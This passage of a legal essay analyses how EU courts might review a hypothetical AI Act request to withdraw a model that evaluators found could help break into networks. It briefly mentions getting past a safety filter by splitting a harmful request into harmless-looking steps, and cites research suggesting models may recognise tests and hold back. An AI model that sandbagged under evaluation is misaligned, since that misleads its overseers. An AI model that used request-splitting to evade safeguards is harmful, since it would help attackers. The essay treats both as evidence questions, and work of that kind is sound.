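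Disclosure is likely to cause more trouble. The European Commission's 2026 procedural regulation gives providers access to the file and at least 21 days to reply, but only in proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider facing withdrawal has to rely on Article 18 of the market surveillance law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which guarantees at least ten working days to reply. The authority must also tell the provider how and by when it can appeal. The provider is therefore guaranteed less time to answer a withdrawal than a fine, although the withdrawal may cost it far more.

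Neither text gives a provider facing withdrawal a right to see the evaluation. That right would have to come from Article 41 of the Charter and the United Parcel Service case, which the Commission lost because it had not disclosed the final version of its economic model. By inference, the Commission would have to disclose the evaluation's tools, number of attempts and scoring rules, and explain how it got from 22 break-ins to "serious help".

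The provider would also want the transcripts, which show whether the model got into a network on its own or after an evaluator nudged it. The provider may have no copy, because the Commission can require it to switch off the logs that record the activity of the Commission's evaluators, and in that case only the Commission knows what the model did.

The Commission would have good reasons to be careful with this material, because the test networks lose their value once a developer has seen them and the transcripts may contain working attack methods. Outside experts could examine the material under a duty of secrecy, as UPS's lawyers examined FedEx's documents. If the provider saw only the total score, a court would probably annul the request. An expert who found evaluator mistakes in five of the 22 successes would have given the provider more than the "slight chance" of a better defence that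 the United Parcel Service judgment requires.

In fining proceedings, the file excludes the panel's internal documents, and the Commission might exclude them in withdrawal proceedings too. It could probably withhold drafts and emails. But if it cites the panel in support of the withdrawal, it should disclose that five members dissented and why, because their reasons are the provider's best arguments.

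### Do the reasons answer the safety argument?

The provider's main objection is that the evaluators tested the model without the safeguards that protect the product. If the Commission replied with a single sentence saying that it does not consider the safeguards sufficient, that would probably not be enough. In Elf Aquitaine, the Court annulled a fine because the Commission had dismissed the company's arguments in much the same way.

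The decision would be much safer if it explained that the evaluators got past the filter in nine of twelve attempts by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, and that the account checks would have detected these attempts only after several days. The provider would then know what it had to contest. The explanation might still be wrong, but the provider would have to prove that under a different plea.

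Although the split panel makes the Commission's reasons harder to write, it makes the conclusion easier to defend. Under the Pfizer judgment, an institution that departs from its experts' opinion needs reasons at least as rigorous as theirs, but a seven-to-five split gives the Commission no single opinion to depart from. It could side with the majority if it explained why the minority's point did not change the result, for instance because the danger comes from unskilled attackers. The provider would then have to show that a view shared by seven independent experts was implausible, which is difficult. If the vote had gone seven to five the other way, the full Pfizer rule would probably apply.

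Judges assess a decision on the facts and law at the time it was taken. The General Court restated this rule when it annulled Meta's designation as a gatekeeper for Marketplace, according to PwC's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as gatekeeper as regards Marketplace*. The Commission cannot supply missing reasons in court. A provider cannot win by improving its model after the decision, but if it installs a much better filter, it can ask the Commission to lift the measure. A refusal would probably be a new act that the provider could challenge.

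### Six out of 40 or 22 out of 40?

Under the Tetra Laval test, judges check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The two scores, 6 of 40 networks at the first attempt and 22 of 40 within ten attempts, can both be correct. A model that gets into 6 of 40 networks at the first attempt has a success rate of 15%. If every network were equally hard and every attempt independent, its chance of getting into a given network at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, so it would be expected to get into about 32 of the 40. But networks differ, and a model that lacks the skill for one of them will fail all ten times, so 22 is a plausible result. The two sides disagree about which score describes a real attacker.

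Research on evaluations gives some support to the Commission's choice. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight hours of computing on one high-end chip was enough for a hypothetical attacker to improve an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark by more than 40% over its starting point, without outside help. A single attempt with no tuning therefore probably understates what a determined attacker could get out of a model. But ten attempts in a simulation without defenders probably overstate the danger, because a real network may have people watching it and one failed attempt can set off an alarm.

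A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart and humans scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model holds back when it notices a test, a low score is weak evidence of safety. High scores can be unreliable too, because the model may have seen the solutions during training.

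The judges could not rule on which test set-up was best, since that would repeat the General Court's mistake of choosing a density for titanium dioxide. But they could check whether the evaluators varied the prompts, reported every run and not just the successful ones, and verified the automatic scoring by hand. Martino Lena's argument that providers make undisclosed choices, such as when to stop testing, applies equally to the Commission's evaluators.

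The most likely gap in the evidence is a missing comparison. "Serious help" means more help than attackers would otherwise have. If nobody tested another model already on the market, or a person using ordinary hacking tools, on the same 40 networks, the evaluation shows what this model can do but not what it adds to attackers' existing abilities. The five dissenters raised this point. The titanium dioxide judgment suggests that a court could annul the request if nothing in the file showed that the Commission had considered this point. The Commission could avoid annulment on this ground by running the comparison, or by explaining why it had no time and what it relied on instead.

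### "Serious and substantiated concern"

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". Under point (a), it can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. Under point (b), it can ask the provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU as a whole. Under point (c), it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the text published by the European Commission, only point (b) includes the condition about serious concern.

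On a literal reading, the Commission needs a stronger case to ask for a better filter than to take the whole model off the market. The provider would argue that this is absurd and that the harsher measure must require at least as strong a case. The Commission could answer that withdrawal also serves to enforce duties unrelated to systemic risk, such as the duty to document a model, so the legislators had a reason not to set the same condition for withdrawal.

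Recital 164, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, supports both sides. It links risk mitigation to "identified systemic risks" and mentions withdrawal separately, which helps the Commission. But it describes all these requests as ways of making providers comply with their obligations. The provider could therefore argue that it carried out every test Article 55 requires, and that the Commission must name an obligation the provider has broken.

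A court would probably hold that a withdrawal based on systemic risk needs at least a serious and substantiated concern. Otherwise the Commission could avoid that requirement by choosing the more severe measure. The Commission would be safest if it established the concern and explained how the provider had failed in its duty to mitigate the risk.

The AI Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern", so judges would probably look to the precautionary cases. In Pfizer, the institutions could not act on conjecture and needed scientific data that adequately supported the existence of a risk. "Substantiated" seems to require the same. "Serious" seems to require more, because the institution in Pfizer was free to decide how much risk was too much, whereas the Act sets a minimum that the Commission cannot lower. "Concern" is weaker than proof, so the Commission would not have to show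 that a cyberattack was more likely than not, which is the standard it must meet for harm in a merger case. The threshold is therefore probably a little above Pfizer's and far below the one for mergers.

The wording also requires the concern to arise from an evaluation under Article 92, so a newspaper report or an alert from the scientific panel could prompt an evaluation but not replace one.

The provider might object that the precautionary principle protects health, consumers and the environment, and that a break-in at an insurance company threatens none of them. The objection has some merit, although an attack on a hospital clearly endangers health. It would probably not help the provider much, because point (b) itself allows the Commission to act on a concern. Judges could use Pfizer to decide what evidence is sufficient without deciding how far the principle extends.

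In the invented case, 22 successes with a documented method and the agreement of seven experts would probably make the concern "substantiated". Whether it was "serious" would depend on a comparison with other tools, which is missing.

### Would a milder measure do?

The Commission could have taken a milder measure, such as asking the provider to stop the model from running hacking tools or to limit that function to security companies that had proved their identity. If the provider had proposed either measure in its reply, the Commission would have to explain why it was not enough. In Tetra Laval, the Court faulted the Commission for refusing to consider a promise about future conduct.

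EU judges often annul a measure as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate, which would make a proportionality plea hard to win. The provider would have a better argument than most applicants, because Article 93 itself allows the Commission to request measures only where necessary. Article 93 says that the AI Office "may" hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, so the Commission is not obliged to do so. But if it skipped the dialogue without an urgent reason, the provider could cite this as evidence that the Commission had not looked for a milder measure.

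The provider would also ask what the Commission knew about the effects of withdrawal. The restrictions on fipronil failed in court because nobody had compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. By inference, a withdrawal request needs at least a short record of that comparison, written before the decision. The record should cover the effects on companies that would have 14 days to rebuild products based on the model, security teams that use it to find holes in their own networks before criminals do, and customers who might move to a rival with weaker safeguards.

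Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop someone in another country from using it to attack a European company. The judges upheld the ban on virginiamycin even though Pfizer could still sell it outside the Community and resistant bacteria cross borders. But a provider could make a stronger argument on this point than Pfizer could have. The ban at least removed the antibiotic from European farms, where the Council thought its use put European consumers at risk, whereas an attacker can work from anywhere. The Commission would have to show that withdrawal would make attacks meaningfully harder, and not just move them to other accounts.

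### Suspending the withdrawal

Suing does not delay the 14-day deadline, so the provider would have to ask the president of the General Court for interim relief, a temporary order suspending the request. The General Court (2024) listed the conditions when its president refused relief to ByteDance. The applicant must show a prima facie case, meaning arguments that look serious at first sight, and urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. If necessary, the judge then weighs the applicant's interests against those on the other side. The judge refuses relief if the applicant fails any of these tests.

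The prima facie case is the easiest condition to meet. According to the Court of Justice's *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), one plea that is not unfounded at first sight is enough, and a plea qualifies if it raises a difficult legal question with no obvious answer. Whether point (c) of Article 93 contains an unstated threshold is probably such a question.

Most companies fail to show urgency, because judges rarely regard financial loss as irreparable. Money can usually make up for it later. The exceptions are losses that threaten the company's survival, substantially affect its market share, or cannot be calculated.

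In 1999, Pfizer and Alpharma asked the president of the Court of First Instance to suspend the antibiotics ban, and he refused both requests. The Court of Justice's *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999) explains that he thought the dispute about precaution needed a very thorough examination, which he could not carry out in urgent proceedings. But the companies could still sell outside the Community, and they had not shown that Pfizer's factory in Rixensart or Alpharma's in Oslo would close. The ban was also due for re-examination by the end of 2000. The president added that public health must take precedence over economic considerations. Times Higher Education reports that one refusal was upheld on appeal.

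ByteDance wanted two groups of duties under the Digital Markets Act suspended. One limited how it could use TikTok's data to launch new products. The other required it to give the Commission an audited description of how it profiles users and to publish an overview. In February 2024 the president found that ByteDance would write the overview itself and could leave out business secrets. It had given practically no figures for its financial loss, and its claim that nobody could quantify the loss was hard to reconcile with the estimate it had submitted.

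Amazon came closest to winning. The Digital Services Act required it to publish an archive of the advertisements on its shopping site, including how long each had run and how many people it had reached. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended the duty to publish the archive, though Amazon still had to compile it. He refused to suspend Amazon's duty to offer recommendations that did not rely on profiling.

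The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because the president of the General Court had invited and relied on further arguments from Amazon about confidentiality without letting the Commission reply. The Vice-President then ruled on the request himself. He accepted that Amazon had a serious case and that the harm was irreparable, since nobody could trace who had read its business secrets or how much damage that had done.

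Amazon still lost on the balance of interests. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, and Amazon had not shown that its existence or long-term development was at risk. If it won the main case, it could stop publishing the archive and develop new strategies in private. A suspension might have delayed the law's aims for years and given Amazon an advantage over other large platforms.

A large AI company with customers all over the world would therefore probably fail to get the withdrawal suspended, for much the same reasons as Pfizer. It could argue that business customers who rebuild their products around a rival's model never come back. But Amazon's expert made a similar claim about sellers who leave a platform, and the Vice-President wanted evidence that this was likely and proof of structural or legal obstacles to regaining the market share. A small company with one model and mostly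 European customers would have a much better chance, provided it submitted its accounts.

A provider that wanted to suspend a request for its model's weights would probably have to show that the evaluators' own security was poor. The Vice-President accepted in Amazon's case that losing control of a secret can cause irreparable harm, but the ByteDance order distinguished publication from disclosure to the Commission, whose officials and experts have a duty of secrecy.

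Even irreparable harm might not be enough to have an order suspended if the model could help people attack hospitals or power grids. It was not enough for the drug company Cambridge Healthcare Supplies after the Commission ordered the withdrawal of appetite suppressants in 2000. The president of the General Court suspended the decision, but the president of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension in April 2001 (Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001)). Nineteen months later the company won its main case, alongside Artegodan. Lifting the suspension was not necessarily wrong, because the president had to decide before anyone had examined the evidence in full. But a company can lose its market while it waits for a judgment in its favour.

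The assumption that money can repair the damage later is also open to some doubt. UPS won its case over the banned merger but received none of the €1.742 billion it claimed in damages. In Amazon's case, the Vice-President held that uncertainty about winning damages does not make a loss irreparable. The rule is understandable, since almost every applicant could plead that uncertainty, but it means that some losses treated as reparable will never be compensated.

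The president of the General Court can freeze a decision within days, before hearing the Commission in full. Amazon obtained such a freeze 22 days after applying. An applicant should request any fallback relief at the outset. Amazon asked for 28 days to comply in case it lost the appeal, but the Vice-President rejected this request as inadmissible, partly because Amazon had not made it at first instance. An AI provider could ask for a suspension limited to vetted business customers, or for a longer transition period. Either would probably fare better in the balance of interests than a request to keep the model on sale to everyone.

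### A judgment after the model has gone

The cases the General Court closed in 2025 took 18.9 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. If 404 nearly identical cases about former MEPs' pensions count as one, the average falls to 16 months. The Court of Justice took 16.7 months on average, so a case that goes to appeal can easily last almost three years. In 2025 the Court of Justice closed 156 appeals and set aside the General Court's decision in 24 of them.

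These averages include many routine cases, such as trade mark disputes, so challenges to decisions about large technology companies are a closer comparison. The dates below are from the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) and *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), Digital Policy Alert's *General Court dismissed Apple’s challenges to gatekeeper designation*, and the orders already described.

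| Case | Action brought | General Court's judgment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (expedited) | November 2023 | July 2024 | 8 months |
| Amazon | July 2023 | November 2025 | 28 months |
| Apple | November 2023 | July 2026 | 32 months |

AI companies replace their models much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December. A provider that sued over the withdrawal of its newest model would probably have released several successors by the time it won an ordinary case. It would still need an interest in winning, which it would probably have because the Commission could make the same request about the next model and the provider might want to claim damages.

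The expedited procedure brings the wait for judgment closer to the length of a model's commercial life. It would suit questions of law, such as whether point (c) has a threshold and whether the Commission had to disclose the transcripts. It probably would not suit a detailed argument about 40 simulated networks, so the provider might have to give up its best scientific plea to get an early judgment. The General Court can refuse to expedite, as it did in the UPS case. Expediting can also make interim relief harder to get. In ByteDance's case, the president treated the early hearing as a reason to doubt that the company would lose its market before judgment.

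Judges who do not want to rely on the two sides' studies could appoint their own experts. In the wood pulp case, the Commission had inferred from producers' similar prices that they were colluding. The Court of Justice commissioned two expert reports, which found the normal working of the market a more plausible explanation. In 1993, more than eight years after the Commission's decision, the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings on price coordination. An expert in the AI case could repeat the 40 tests, but the model might be obsolete by then, and many of the people who know how to run such tests work for providers or for the authorities. It would probably be more useful to ask an expert a narrow question, such as whether competent evaluators would have compared the model with other tools. The judges could then decide whether the Commission had ignored a relevant factor.

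### How closely should the judges look?

The best argument for judicial restraint is that wrongly annulling an order could put a dangerous model back on sale, and the resulting harm, such as an attack on a hospital, could be irreversible. The Commission also has technical staff and answers to the European Parliament, unlike the courts. Judges would review an evaluation a year or more after it was done, when its methods might seem crude.

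However, courts defer to technical judgments because of the institution's expertise, which the Commission would still have to demonstrate. The experts in the Munich microscope case worked with an established kind of instrument, whereas testing AI models for dangerous abilities is a young field without agreed methods like those of toxicology, as the gap between 6 and 22 successes shows. The Commission also issues the guidelines, carries out the evaluation and decides what follows from it, so nobody else checks the result before the provider loses access to the market. Most of the evidence consists of counts, settings and transcripts, which the provider's experts can check and explain to a court.

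The argument from danger against close review is much stronger when a provider asks for interim relief than at the final judgment. The judge has a few weeks to decide an urgent request, and a mistake could allow an attack. By the final judgment, the model will usually have been off the market for a year or longer, and the Commission can make a new request if it has better evidence. Close review at that stage would therefore do little harm to safety, and it would show the Commission how to test the next model properly.

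Close review could still cause some harm before a decision is made, because officials who expect it may spend months perfecting a file while a dangerous model stays on sale. The Act reduces this problem by letting the Commission ask for quicker, milder measures first. Judges could also take real urgency into account, as they did when they accepted incomplete assessments of the neonicotinoids. A two-week evaluation of a model that criminals were already using should not have to be as complete as a six-month study.

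### If the provider refuses

Under Article 101, in the text published by the European Commission, a provider that ignores the request and keeps selling the model risks a fine for intentionally or negligently failing to comply.

Challenging the request in court does not protect the provider from a fine, although the fine would probably lose its basis if the court later annulled the request. Legal advice that a "request" is not binding would probably not protect the provider either. In Schenker (2013), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that wrong legal advice does not exempt a company from a fine.

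The Commission could instead fine the provider for breaking Article 55, for example because the provider assessed the risk badly. That would require different evidence. The 22 successful break-ins might justify a serious concern about the model, but they would not prove negligence, since a careful company can run sensible tests and still underestimate its product's risks. A company that the Commission accuses of an infringement gets the benefit of the doubt, so the same evaluation could be enough to support a withdrawal but not a fine.

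Judges have much more power over the amount of the fine than over anything else in the case. For example, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €8 billion faces a maximum fine of €240 million. If the Commission fines it €120 million for defying a withdrawal order for six months, and the court finds that the deadline was unclear for the first two, the judges can use their unlimited jurisdiction to reduce the fine to €80 million or choose another figure they think fits better. If they could only review legality, they would have to annul the fine or leave it unchanged.

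Article 101 contains no formula for calculating a fine. It refers to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, to proportionality, and to any commitments the provider made to the Commission or under a code of practice. This gives the court freedom that probably favours a provider that signed the code and cooperated until the dispute began. The court can also raise a fine, though it seldom does. In 2007 the General Court increased BASF's fine for a cartel in an animal feed additive from €34.97 million to €35.024 million.

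Article 101's rules for setting the amount mention a "periodic penalty payment", a charge for each day of non-compliance, but the article only empowers the Commission to impose fines. This suggests that the Commission cannot charge a provider by the day and would have to fine it again if it still did not comply.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Under the procedural regulation, each request for information or for access to a model restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period does not run while a case about the Commission's decision is before the courts. A provider that defied a withdrawal request in 2027 could therefore receive the fine in the late 2030s.
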